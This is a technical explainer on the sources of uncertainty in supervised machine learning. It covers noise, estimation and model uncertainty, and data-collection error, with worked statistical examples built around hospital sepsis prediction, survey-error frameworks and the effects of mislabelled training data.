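# Sources of uncertainty in supervised machine learning: noise, model uncertainty and data-collection error as statisticians see them

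## Three ways a learned prediction can be wrong

Supervised machine learning fits a predictive rule to examples whose outcomes are already recorded. A bank can fit one to past loans, for example, and a statistical office can fit one to job descriptions that clerks have coded. The rule's predictions for new cases can be wrong for three reasons. First, cases with identical records can have different outcomes by chance. Second, the rule may be learned imperfectly, because there were too few examples or the rule had the wrong form. Third, the examples may misrepresent the world.

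Researchers in machine learning call the chance variation *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise, and the doubt that comes from imperfect learning *epistemic* uncertainty. Most of their work on uncertainty covers only these two. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), five statisticians in Munich, argue in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that the way data come into being is a separate source of uncertainty, and that research on measuring uncertainty has largely ignored it.

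### Inputs, outcomes and the true relation

A hospital might want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals already use models for this, and some have performed poorly in outside evaluations. The inputs, or features, are a patient's vital signs: heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure. X stands for these inputs in general and x for one patient's values. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis within the next twelve hours and 0 if not. The training data are the pairs of inputs and outcomes in former patients' files.

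Analysts pick a family of candidate models and a loss function, which penalizes each prediction according to how far it lies from the outcome. Training searches the family for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The real aim, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is a low expected loss over every patient who might arrive, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], where h is the model and ℓ the loss. Nobody can compute this without knowing the distribution from which patients come, so analysts use the average training loss as a stand-in.

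The target of learning is the conditional distribution f(y|x), the probability of each outcome among patients with readings x. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of such patients who develop sepsis. Gruber and colleagues treat f(y|x) as the complete, true relation between inputs and outcome, which does not depend on the choice of model or on defects in real records. A model that has only X cannot do better than to report f(y|x). In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) show that the usual loss function for two-class problems trains a model to estimate this probability.

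Before anyone relies on the model, analysts check it on test data, which are records they held back from training. Deployment means using the model on new patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Splitting the records at random makes the test data resemble the training data, but next year's patients may not resemble last year's. A difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between training and deployment is called distribution shift.

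Duarte and colleagues describe a common source of data-collection error. Analysts often train a model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, although positives are rare where the model is used. Suppose 5 percent of the patients on a ward develop sepsis. A model trained on a half-and-half set will then assign a 50 percent chance of sepsis to some patients whose real chance is 5 percent, even if septic and non-septic patients look just as they did in training. Testing the model on held-back records with the same half-and-half mixture would not reveal the error.

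### One patient, four sources of doubt

Suppose 20 percent of patients with certain readings develop sepsis, and a patient with those readings has just arrived.

Even if we knew f(y|x) exactly, we could give this patient only a probability of 20 percent, not a definite outcome. The remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, and Gruber and colleagues define it as the conditional variance Var(Y|x). For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 here, and data on more patients would not reduce it. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero only when the readings fully determine the outcome. For outcomes in several categories, entropy can be used instead of variance.

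But the hospital does not know the 20 percent and has to estimate it. If 40 former patients had these readings, we would expect about 8 to have developed sepsis, but the number could easily be 5 or 11 by chance. The standard error of the estimated share is the square root of 0.16/40, or about 6 percentage points. With 4,000 such patients it would be 0.6 points. This is estimation uncertainty, the part of epistemic uncertainty that exists because the training sample is finite. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it "approximation uncertainty". The Munich group avoids that term because statisticians use "approximation error" for the distance between the best model in the family and the best possible prediction.

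Model uncertainty arises whenever the chosen family of models does not contain the true relation. For example, sepsis can cause either a fever or an abnormally low temperature. If every model in the family makes risk rise steadily with temperature, the estimates for patients with low temperatures will be too low, and more records will make those estimates more precise without correcting them. Model uncertainty and estimation uncertainty together make up epistemic uncertainty. The bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics, expresses the split between the two mathematically.

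Data-collection error is any gap between the recorded data and what people meant to capture, whether it comes from selection, missing entries, mismeasured inputs or wrong labels. Suppose the model family is adequate and the hospital has files on 40,000 patients with these readings, but it takes its sepsis labels from billing codes, and the coders miss one case in four. The recorded share with sepsis is then 15 percent, when the true share is 20. The estimate will settle at 15 percent, with a standard error below 0.2 points. Test data from the same files will also show about 15 percent, so no amount of checking against the same billing codes will reveal that the prediction is 5 points too low.

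These errors have different remedies. More files help reduce estimation uncertainty, a richer model family helps reduce model uncertainty, and wrong billing codes require someone to read the charts. Some experimental evidence supports separating at least noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, from epistemic uncertainty. In active learning, analysts choose which cases to have labelled next. Gruber and colleagues report a 2022 experiment by Nguyen and others in which labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

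### Why "irreducible" depends on what someone measured

Aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced by measuring more features, even if the process being predicted stays the same, although textbooks often call it irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible. Consider the throw of a die. If nobody measures anything before the throw, X is empty, each face has probability 1/6, and the variance of the number is 35/12, or about 2.9, all of it noise. If an instrument reveals, as the die leaves the hand, whether it will land on a low number (1 to 3) or a high one (4 to 6), the variance given that reading falls to 2/3. An observer who could record the starting position and every rotation, and who knew the mechanics, could name the face in advance, and the variance would be zero.

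Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same point with a plot of two groups of cases that overlap along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add that a model with more features needs more data to fit, so the extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty. A hospital that adds a blood test to the vital signs may find that patients who looked alike now fall into a high-risk and a low-risk group, but it also has fewer past patients who match a new one on every reading.

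Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only in the sense that collecting more cases with the same features cannot reduce it. Gruber and colleagues advise against defining it as irreducible unless the author says what would count as a reduction. They worry that the word directs attention to sample size, so people forget that they can also design the data, for instance by measuring a further feature or measuring an existing one better. Defining aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x) avoids this problem, because the definition is exact once X is fixed. The definition also works whether or not the world is random, because in nearly every application the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome.

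### Where the words come from

The double meaning is as old as probability theory. In the chapter *Duality*, Hacking (2006, first published in 1975) dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens printed the first textbook in 1657, the London merchant John Graunt drew inferences from records of deaths in 1662, and the young Leibniz thought of applying numerical probabilities to questions of law. Probability as a stable frequency, such as a death rate, is called aleatory, from the Latin word for dice. Probability as a degree of belief, such as a judge's confidence in a claim, is called epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge.

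Risk analysts in the 1990s extended the distinction between aleatory and epistemic from probability to uncertainty. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes the safety assessment of a nuclear-waste repository in New Mexico, which accounted separately for disruptions that might occur at the site over 10,000 years and for the analysts' uncertainty about many of the inputs to their calculations. Also in 1996, Hora argued that total uncertainty has an aleatory and an epistemic part, but that the two often cannot be clearly and uniquely separated.

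In National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel that reviewed official guidance on earthquake hazard judged the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty more harshly. Analysts can treat earthquakes in a region as random events, or they can model many individual faults whose positions and stresses they do not know. Both approaches give about the same average hazard, but the fault model treats much of the apparent randomness as ignorance. The panel called the classification ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic, and it doubted that decisions should depend on the classification. Uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatory before the flip and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, yet a rational person would bet the same in both cases. The example is sound for a bet that must be placed now, but it has less force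 when a decision-maker can wait or look, as a doctor can by ordering another test.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take a pragmatic approach, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options and can change from one model to the next.

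Senge and others brought the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" into machine learning in 2014, in work on medical decisions, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought them to a wide audience in deep learning. The terms narrowed in meaning along the way. For Hora, the missing knowledge behind epistemic uncertainty could include expert judgement, further variables and the right class of model. Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data will remove, and note that people often call it "model uncertainty". They define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, such as sensor noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat model uncertainty separately but argue that it essentially disappears for very flexible methods, including deep neural networks.

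Gruber and colleagues reject this, arguing that flexibility helps only if all the relevant features are available and free of measurement error. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman say their claim holds only when other assumptions about the data are taken for granted. Given enough files, a flexible network can learn the relation between the *recorded* vital signs and the *recorded* diagnosis. Whether that is the relation a doctor cares about depends on the records, not on the network's flexibility. Researchers also still dispute whether "epistemic" means "reducible", judging by the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026).

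### Total survey error

Survey statisticians have long had a framework, called total survey error, that lists what can go wrong at each step from the first idea to the finished data file. Error here means any random or systematic departure of the data from the truth or, where "truth" doesn't apply, from what someone intended to capture. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to traces of behaviour on online platforms, reserves the word "bias" for systematic error.

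The framework has two lines. The measurement line concerns what the data record about each unit. A survey of unemployment, for example, starts from a construct, the idea of being out of work. The designers turn the construct into a measurement, which is a question with a particular wording. A person gives a response, and staff process it into a code. Validity error arises if the question does not match the construct, measurement error if the response departs from the true value, and processing error if someone miscodes or mistypes the response.

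The representation line concerns who is in the data. It starts with a target population, such as all adults in a country, and moves to a frame, the list from which the office can draw names. People without a listed address are missing from the frame (coverage error). The office draws a sample, which differs from the frame by chance (sampling error), and only some of the people in it respond (nonresponse error). Statisticians usually reweight the respondents to make up for these gaps, but the weights can introduce adjustment error.

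In the University of Michigan's online course *The Total Data Quality Framework*, Brady West and colleagues extended the scheme beyond surveys. Much of the data in machine learning, such as hospital files, was created for another purpose, so it involved no survey questions or sampling. The companion course, *Measuring Total Data Quality*, therefore uses more general names for the dimensions: validity, origin and processing for measurement; access, source and missingness for representation; and analysis. These correspond roughly to the steps of a survey as follows.

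| Step in a survey | Error that can enter | Total data quality dimension | Example in the sepsis files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct to measurement | Validity error | Validity | Billing codes reflect what the hospital charged for, which is not the same as who had sepsis |
| Measurement to response | Measurement error | Data origin | A loose sensor gives a false heart rate |
| Response to processed record | Processing error | Data processing | A script reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius |
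| Target population to frame | Coverage error | Data access | The files cover intensive care but not the general wards |
| Frame to sample | Sampling error | Data source | The 40 patients with the relevant readings include, by chance, only 5 cases |
| Sample to respondents | Nonresponse error | Data missingness | Patients who move to another hospital leave no outcome behind |

Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), methodologists at the Dutch and Spanish statistical offices, work out this translation in more detail in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*. They consider it wrong by definition to call training labels the "ground truth". They treat a recorded input as a true value plus an error, x = x⁰ + ε, and do the same for a recorded outcome. For classes, they describe the errors with a matrix of the probabilities that a case of one true class is recorded as another. In the billing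 example, a true case of sepsis has probability 0.75 of being recorded as sepsis and 0.25 of being recorded as no sepsis.

The representation line is harder to carry over, and Puts and colleagues explain why with an example from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. A machine makes bolts and a worker packs them in boxes of 100. The number of defective bolts in one box is fixed, and one could find it by opening the box. The number the machine makes on average is a property of the process, and no single box is enough to determine it. Official statistics mostly describe a fixed population, like the bolts in the box, such as the unemployed in a given country in a given month. A predictive model has to describe the process, because its users want to apply it to cases that do not exist yet. Deming concluded in 1941 that even a complete census is a sample. In the same way, a hospital with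 a file on every patient it treated last year has a sample of the process that will produce next year's patients, and that process may change.

Puts and colleagues distinguish the training population, which is the process behind the training data, from the target population of the application. They point out that a random split draws both the training and test sets from the training population. A good test result therefore supports internal validity, meaning that the model has captured relations present in those data, but it does not show whether those relations hold elsewhere. Other statisticians have objected that survey errors are difficult to translate into machine-learning terms. Puts and colleagues concede this, and also that their proposal does not quantify the errors. At present, the framework is a checklist of where an analyst should look for them.

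Prediction also differs from estimating a population total. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) argues that when the final goal is prediction, errors should arise in the training data in much the same way as they will in deployment. If a hospital ward's thermometers read half a degree too high and will go on doing so, a model fitted to their readings needs no correction. It will need correcting if the hospital buys more accurate thermometers. This argument applies to errors in the inputs but not to errors in the labels, because a model trained on billing codes as labels for sepsis learns to predict the codes, when the doctor needs a forecast of sepsis itself.

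### Data as a source of its own

Gruber and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent accounts of how these sources fit together. They first define epistemic uncertainty as everything in a prediction's uncertainty except the noise, Var(Y|x), which leaves no room for a third kind. Later they add a third kind, "data uncertainty", which is doubt about how a dataset relates to the real world and about what happened while people made it. In their conclusion, they call their first definition of epistemic uncertainty "vague and therefore of limited value".

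The three sources therefore overlap, as the hospital's files show. Random errors in recorded heart rates make the readings less informative, which raises Var(Y|x) and looks like noise. Missed diagnoses shift the probability that the model learns, a bias that the Munich statisticians class as a form of model uncertainty that a larger sample will not reduce. Sampling error is on the survey statisticians' list and is also the cause of estimation uncertainty. It seems best to read the scheme as combining two classifications, one of the kinds of uncertainty that remain about a prediction (aleatoric and epistemic) and one of the causes of that uncertainty, which include data-collection error.

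The case for keeping the third source, which could be seen as redundant, rests on the billing example. There, adding more files, the usual cure for epistemic uncertainty, and testing on held-back files, the usual check on a model, both failed without warning. An analyst who thinks only in terms of noise and imperfect learning has no particular reason to ask how the labels were produced.

The charge of neglect needs some qualification. Gruber and colleagues themselves cite Begoli and others, who in 2019 counted data quality and label quality among the uncertainties of medical decision models. A later review, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024), names data and model as the two main sources of uncertainty and places distribution shift under data. The charge best fits methods that quantify the uncertainty of each prediction,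 most of which take the training data as given.

The phrase "data uncertainty" can mislead readers because it has three meanings. Often it means noise, a usage recorded in a paper in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Some authors mean the variation that would come from drawing a different training sample, which is a matter of estimation. Gruber and colleagues mean doubt about how the data were made, and Fakour and colleagues use the phrase similarly broadly. A method described as measuring "data uncertainty" will nearly always measure noise, and its output does not show whether the coders missed a quarter of the cases.

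## What theory says about noise, estimation and the choice of model

Under squared error, the expected error of a prediction is exactly the sum of one part for noise, one for estimation and one for the choice of model. But this decomposition averages over hypothetical training sets, and it treats f(y|x), the relation between the outcome and the recorded features, as the truth.

### Splitting the squared error

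Take patients with one particular set of readings x, and write μ for their mean outcome E(Y|x). Under squared error, μ is the best prediction anyone can make from x. Training on one sample of past patients gives a prediction ŷ, and another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different one. Let m be the average of ŷ over all such samples. The error on a new patient is then the sum of three gaps:

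Y − ŷ = (Y − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − ŷ)

The first gap is the new patient's chance departure from the mean. The second is the difference between the average prediction and that mean. The third arises by chance from the particular sample the analyst has.

Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. In (Y − μ)(μ − m), the second factor is a constant and the first averages to zero. The same reasoning removes (μ − m)(m − ŷ). In (Y − μ)(m − ŷ), the two factors are independent, because the new patient was not in the training data, and each averages to zero. Only the squares remain:

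E(Y − ŷ)² = Var(Y|x) + (μ − m)² + Var(ŷ)

This is the bias-variance decomposition. Gruber and colleagues match its first term to aleatoric uncertainty, the squared bias (μ − m)² to model uncertainty, and the variance of ŷ to estimation uncertainty.

If patients with an abnormally low temperature have a true sepsis risk of 20 percent, a family of models in which risk can only rise with temperature might predict 12 percent for them on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across training samples. The expected squared error is then 0.16 (noise) + 0.0064 (squared bias) + 0.0009 (variance) = 0.1673. An 8-point error in the predicted risk could matter a lot to a doctor, yet it adds only about 4 percent to the expected squared error, because nearly all of the total is noise. Analysts who compare models by their overall loss could easily overlook the error. They usually can't compute the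 three terms separately from real records, because the true risk μ is unknown.

The terms in the formula also match the sources of uncertainty only loosely. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, prove that bias is the sum of approximation error, which is the distance between the truth and the best model in the family, and "estimation bias", which can be negative. Many texts equate bias with approximation error alone. Brown and Ali illustrate the difference with stumps, models that split the cases once and predict one number on each side. The average of two stumps that split at different points has three levels, so it is not a stump, and it can fit better than any stump. In their simulation with regression trees, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although even the best tree of that size would still have made errors. A bias of zero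 therefore doesn't prove that the family contains the true relation. The variance doesn't have a single source either, because it includes the error from training runs that stop short of the best fit.

Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that, under mild conditions, only one class of loss functions allows a clean split of error into bias and variance. The class includes squared error and, after a small adjustment, cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It excludes absolute error and the count of misclassified cases. Variance can even reduce the number of misclassified cases. Suppose 80 percent of certain patients have a condition, but most training samples produce a model that predicts its absence. A model that departs from the majority predicts the condition and is right more often, so the more the models vary, the fewer mistakes they make on average.

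### A regression with numbers

For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, Brown and Ali's complications disappear, and one can follow the terms by hand. Suppose that Y really is a linear function of a single feature x plus normal noise with variance 4, and that an analyst fits a line to 25 observations. The family contains the truth, so the bias is zero. For a new case that lies d standard deviations from the mean of x, the variance of the prediction error is

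4 × (1 + 1/25 + d²/25)

The 1 represents the new case's own noise. The 1/25 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and d²/25 comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further out the new case lies.

| Training cases | Distance from the mean of x | Noise variance | Estimation variance | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 4 | 0.16 | 4.16 | 2.04 |
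| 25 | 3 | 4 | 1.60 | 5.60 | 2.37 |
| 2,500 | 3 | 4 | 0.016 | 4.016 | 2.00 |

With 25 cases, estimation error accounts for 4 percent of the total variance at the centre of the data and 29 percent at the edge. With 2,500 cases, estimation error nearly disappears, but the noise is unchanged.

When the noise is known, the variances in this regression add, so 4 for the noise and 1.6 for estimation give a total of 5.6. The corresponding standard deviations are 2 and 1.26, and the total is 2.37 rather than their sum, 3.26. Gruber and colleagues use a regression of this kind to argue that total uncertainty does not split additively into noise and estimation uncertainty, even in so simple a model. This holds for the prediction interval, their measure of total uncertainty, because its width depends on the standard deviation. It is wrong for variances with known noise, and their own bias-variance derivation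 ends in a sum.

A second difficulty is that the analyst does not know that the noise variance is 4. The only evidence is the scatter of the 25 points around the fitted line, and in 95 percent of samples the resulting estimate would lie anywhere between about 2.0 and 6.6. The standard 95 percent interval at the edge of the data is

ŷ ± 2.07 × σ̂ × √1.4

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The multiplier would be 1.96 if the noise were known, and the increase to 2.07 allows for doubt about σ̂. That doubt is epistemic uncertainty about the size of the aleatoric part, and it multiplies both components, so it has no place of its own in a sum. In their conclusion, Gruber and colleagues say only that the additive formula is "not universally valid", and the example bears out this weaker claim.

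### What a wrong model converges to

If the family does not contain the true relation, more data still make the fitted model settle down, but on the wrong answer. Most training maximizes likelihood: it looks for the parameters θ under which the recorded outcomes are most probable, which means maximizing the average of log p(y|x; θ) over the training cases. As cases accumulate, this average approaches its expected value over the whole population. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model p lies from the truth f:

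KL(f, p) = E[log f(Y|X)] − E[log p(Y|X; θ)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first term does not contain θ, so the parameters that maximize the expected log-likelihood also minimize the divergence. The fitted model thus converges to the member of the family closest to the truth. Gruber and colleagues sketch the proof, which does not assume that the truth belongs to the family, and recommend likelihood methods even for misspecified models.

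The closest member of a model family can still be far from the truth. Suppose that the true relation is a parabola, Y = x² plus noise with variance 4, that x follows a standard normal distribution, and that the analyst fits a straight line with constant noise variance. Because the parabola and the distribution of x are both symmetric about zero, the best line is flat, at a height of 1. With a million cases, the analyst would know this line almost exactly, but it would still predict 1 at x = 3, where the true mean is 9.

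The fitted noise variance converges to 6 instead of 4, because the noise term is the only part of the model that can account for the scatter the curve produces. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a general flaw of current methods for measuring uncertainty, in which systematic misfit inflates the estimate of noise but is left out of the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

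The line's 95 percent prediction interval runs from about −3.8 to 5.8 for every x. It contains 82 percent of the outcomes at x = 2 and about 5 percent of those at x = 3. Yet it contains very nearly 95 percent of outcomes over the whole population, because it is too wide for the many cases near the centre. Checking average coverage on held-back cases would therefore not reveal the low coverage at x = 2 and x = 3.

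The closest model also depends on which cases are in the data, since the divergence is an average over X. If x were spread evenly from 0 to 3, the best line through the same parabola would have a slope of 3 instead of 0. If the model contains the true relation, however, the same parameters are best wherever the cases lie.

Analysts can compare candidate families with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes the log-likelihood for the number of parameters. Gruber and colleagues explain that it estimates twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence up to a constant that depends on the unknown truth. Analysts can therefore use it to judge whether a parabola fits better than a line, but not how far the better of the two still is from f.

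### Features that nobody recorded

A missing feature also leaves an error that more cases will not remove, and here even the best model for the recorded features is affected. Let Z be the missing feature. The law of total variance gives

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x, Z)] + Var(E[Y|x, Z])

where both averages run over the values of Z among cases with the same x. The first term is the noise that would remain if someone recorded Z. The second is the spread between the groups that Z distinguishes.

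In an example by Gruber and colleagues, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of x, and Z = 1 raises the outcome by 1. The noise variance is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, or 0.15 on average. Each group's mean lies 0.5 from the overall mean, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance when Z is left out. The apparent noise variance is then 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, four times the true value in the first group and twice that in the second.

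Whether the 0.25 is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what someone measures, as with the throw of a die. Gruber and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be cleanly separated.

A missing feature can make the noise look too small for some cases. If Z has no effect on the mean and the variances are again 0.1 and 0.2, the apparent noise is 0.15 for everyone. A nominal 95 percent interval then covers about 98 percent of outcomes in the quieter group and 91 percent in the noisier one. If Z does affect the mean and the example is otherwise unchanged, the noisier group's variance is still understated whenever the effect is smaller than about 0.45, because the spread between the group means then adds less than the 0.05 needed to bring the apparent noise up to 0.2.

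Ordinary training would not select such a feature even if it were in the dataset, because it doesn't improve the predicted mean. Gruber and colleagues mention the identity of the annotator who labelled each case as one possibility, because some annotators are more reliable than others.

With yes-or-no outcomes the two effects nearly always occur together, because one probability determines both the mean and the variance. Suppose the patients with a 20 percent risk of sepsis consist of two equal groups, with risks of 5 and 35 percent, that a blood test would tell apart. The variances within the groups are 0.0475 and 0.2275, which average 0.1375. The spread between the groups adds 0.15², or 0.0225, and the total is 0.16, the variance for a 20 percent risk. A model without the blood test understates both the risk and the noise for the high-risk patients.

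In this example and the previous ones, the prediction is right on average for patients with the same x. But the estimated effect of a recorded feature can be badly wrong if that feature is related to the missing one. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of sepsis from 10 to 5 percent in mild cases and from 40 to 30 percent in severe ones. Doctors give it mainly to severe cases, who make up 80 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of the others. If nobody records severity, the recorded risk is 25 percent with the drug and 16 percent without it. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Both figures are correct forecasts as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way, but they would mislead anyone who used them to decide whom to treat.

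### Does a flexible network remove model uncertainty?

The claim that model uncertainty essentially disappears for deep networks rests on universal approximation results from 1989, which show that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. A network could closely fit the parabola above, so the argument holds for errors of that kind.

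Gruber and colleagues make the claim conditional on complete and error-free features, and their example with the missing binary feature does not meet that condition. In that example, a perfect network trained on unlimited data would still miss each group's mean by 0.5 and estimate the noise as 0.40. Changing the network would not help, because its inputs do not contain the missing information.

This dispute is partly about terminology. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x). Under that definition, the effect of a missing feature counts as noise, and the network has no model uncertainty left. They conclude the opposite because they compare the network with the relation that includes Z. Missing features therefore don't refute the claim about flexible networks under their own definition, but they show how limited the claim is, since the error can remain and simply be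 counted as noise instead of model uncertainty. Wrong labels, such as the hospital's billing codes, are a stronger objection because the bias they cause cannot be counted as noise in the true outcome.

The condition holds more closely in some applications than in others. It comes closest to holding in image annotation, where the annotators see only the image, so only the image and differences between annotators can affect the label. Gruber and colleagues contrast this with predicting a product's star rating from the text of a customer's review, where the customer may have had reasons for the rating that are not in the text. Vital signs are more like the review, since they record only a small part of a patient's state of health.

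Universal approximation guarantees that a good network exists, but training on a finite sample may not find it, even when every feature is present and correct. Analysts also regularize networks to keep them from fitting the noise, for example by penalizing large weights, and this introduces systematic error into the predictions.

Suppose that in the regression with 25 cases, the true slope is 1 per standard deviation of x, and the analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the square of the slope. With a penalty of 5, the fitted slope shrinks to 25/30 of its value, or 0.83 on average. Three standard deviations from the mean, the prediction is then off by 0.5 on average, so its squared bias is 0.25. The penalty also lowers the estimation variance from 1.60 to 1.16, so the combined error falls from 1.60 to 1.41. An uncertainty estimate based on variance alone would be 1.16 and would miss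 the squared bias, which is present even though the model family contains the true line.

Jiménez and colleagues call for more attention to this bias. They accept that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators. One of them, Waegeman, co-wrote the 2019 survey that Gruber and colleagues criticize. In a simulation, they trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks smoothed out the oscillation, and their noise estimates included the resulting misfit. Their predictions were so similar that the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Unlike the error from a missing feature, this kind of bias can shrink with more data. For example, with 2,500 cases, the same ridge penalty would reduce the slope by only 0.2 percent.

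### More parameters than examples

Textbooks usually add a trade-off to the bias-variance decomposition. A richer family of models lowers the bias but raises the variance, so the error is lowest at some intermediate size. Many modern networks have more parameters than training examples and do not follow this pattern. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new cases can fall, rise to a peak around the point where the model can just fit every training example exactly, and then fall again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that researchers described this "double descent" about three decades ago, and that it also occurs in linear models.

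Double descent changes the trade-off but leaves the decomposition intact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it largely to the variance, which can grow very large near the point of exact fit. Beyond that point, many sets of parameters fit the data equally well, and choosing the smallest one can bring the variance down again. In simulations for *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026), the peak came entirely from variance, while the bias changed smoothly. Larger models are not always better, and whether the second descent occurs depends partly on the signal-to-noise ratio.

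Adding training data can also make variance peak. *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) reports simulations that average the predictions of 100 models of increasing size. The peak came as the number of training cases approached the size of the models. With more than 100 cases, bias and variance both declined steadily, and the error settled at a minimum set by the noise.

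## What theory says about flawed data

The results so far rest on the assumption that the recorded inputs and outcomes are correct. If they are wrong, as with the hospital's billing codes, a larger sample will not correct the model. For most kinds of flaw, statisticians can calculate how far the learned relation is from the true one.

### Wrong labels

Let Y be the true outcome, 1 or 0, and Ỹ the outcome that someone recorded. A false 1 is a true 0 that someone recorded as a 1, and a false 0 is the reverse. Gruber and colleagues derive what a model learns from such records:

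P(Ỹ = 1|x) = P(Y = 1|x) + P(false 1|x) − P(false 0|x)

The last two terms cancel only if, for every x, false 1s and false 0s are equally common among cases with that x.

Random labeling errors that are equally likely for either outcome do not cancel when one outcome is more common than the other. Suppose coders get 5 percent of labels wrong whatever the true outcome. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 10 percent, 100 have sepsis and 900 do not. The coders miss 5 of the 100 and wrongly record sepsis for 45 of the 900. The files then show 140 cases, and the model learns a risk of 14 percent. In general, if both outcomes have error rate c and the true risk is p, false 1s have probability c(1 − p) and false 0s have probability cp, so the bias is c(1 − 2p).

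| True risk | False 1s | False 0s | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 77% |

The mistakes pull every estimate towards 50 percent, and the relative error is largest for rare outcomes. They also look like noise. For patients with a true risk of 1 percent, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.0099, but the variance calculated from the records is 0.056.

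Labeling errors could in principle cancel out even when their rates are unequal. In an example by Gruber and colleagues, the true probability is 80 percent and annotators record 10 percent of the true 1s as 0s. For the errors to cancel, annotators would have to record 40 percent of the true 0s as 1s. Even then, the errors would cancel only at 80 percent. At a true probability of 50 percent, the same error rates would produce a learned probability of 65 percent.

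Numerical outcomes are less vulnerable to error than yes-or-no labels. A bathroom scale can read too high or too low whatever the true weight, so its errors can average zero. Such errors make the relation harder to estimate but don't bias the estimate. A mistake in a yes-or-no label can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0, so the direction of the error depends on the true value. Still, if the errors in a numerical outcome are larger for some cases than for others and the model ignores this, its prediction intervals will be too narrow for some cases and too wide for others.

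### Decisions, corrections and individual patients

If labeling mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the learned risk is c + (1 − 2c)p, where c is the error rate and p is the true risk. As long as c is below one half, the learned risk rises with the true risk and is above 50 percent exactly when the true risk is. A classifier that only names the more likely class can therefore make the right decisions from wrong probabilities. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a version of this for K classes and one family of training objectives. If mistakes fall evenly on the other classes, the most likely class stays the same for any error rate below (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent with ten classes. At an error rate of 80 percent, pictures of cats would be labeled "cat" 20 percent of the time and given each of the nine wrong labels about 9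 percent of the time.

Other work reaches a similar result through the loss function. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction, so every prediction has the same expected loss when labels are uniformly random. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that a classifier that minimizes such a loss on unlimited data is also optimal for clean data if the labelling mistakes are spread evenly across the classes.

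These guarantees help less when people act at a threshold other than 50 percent. Suppose a hospital starts treatment at a predicted risk of 10 percent. If the coders get 5 percent of labels wrong, a prediction of 10 percent corresponds to a true risk of 5.6 percent, and the hospital will treat many patients it meant to leave untreated.

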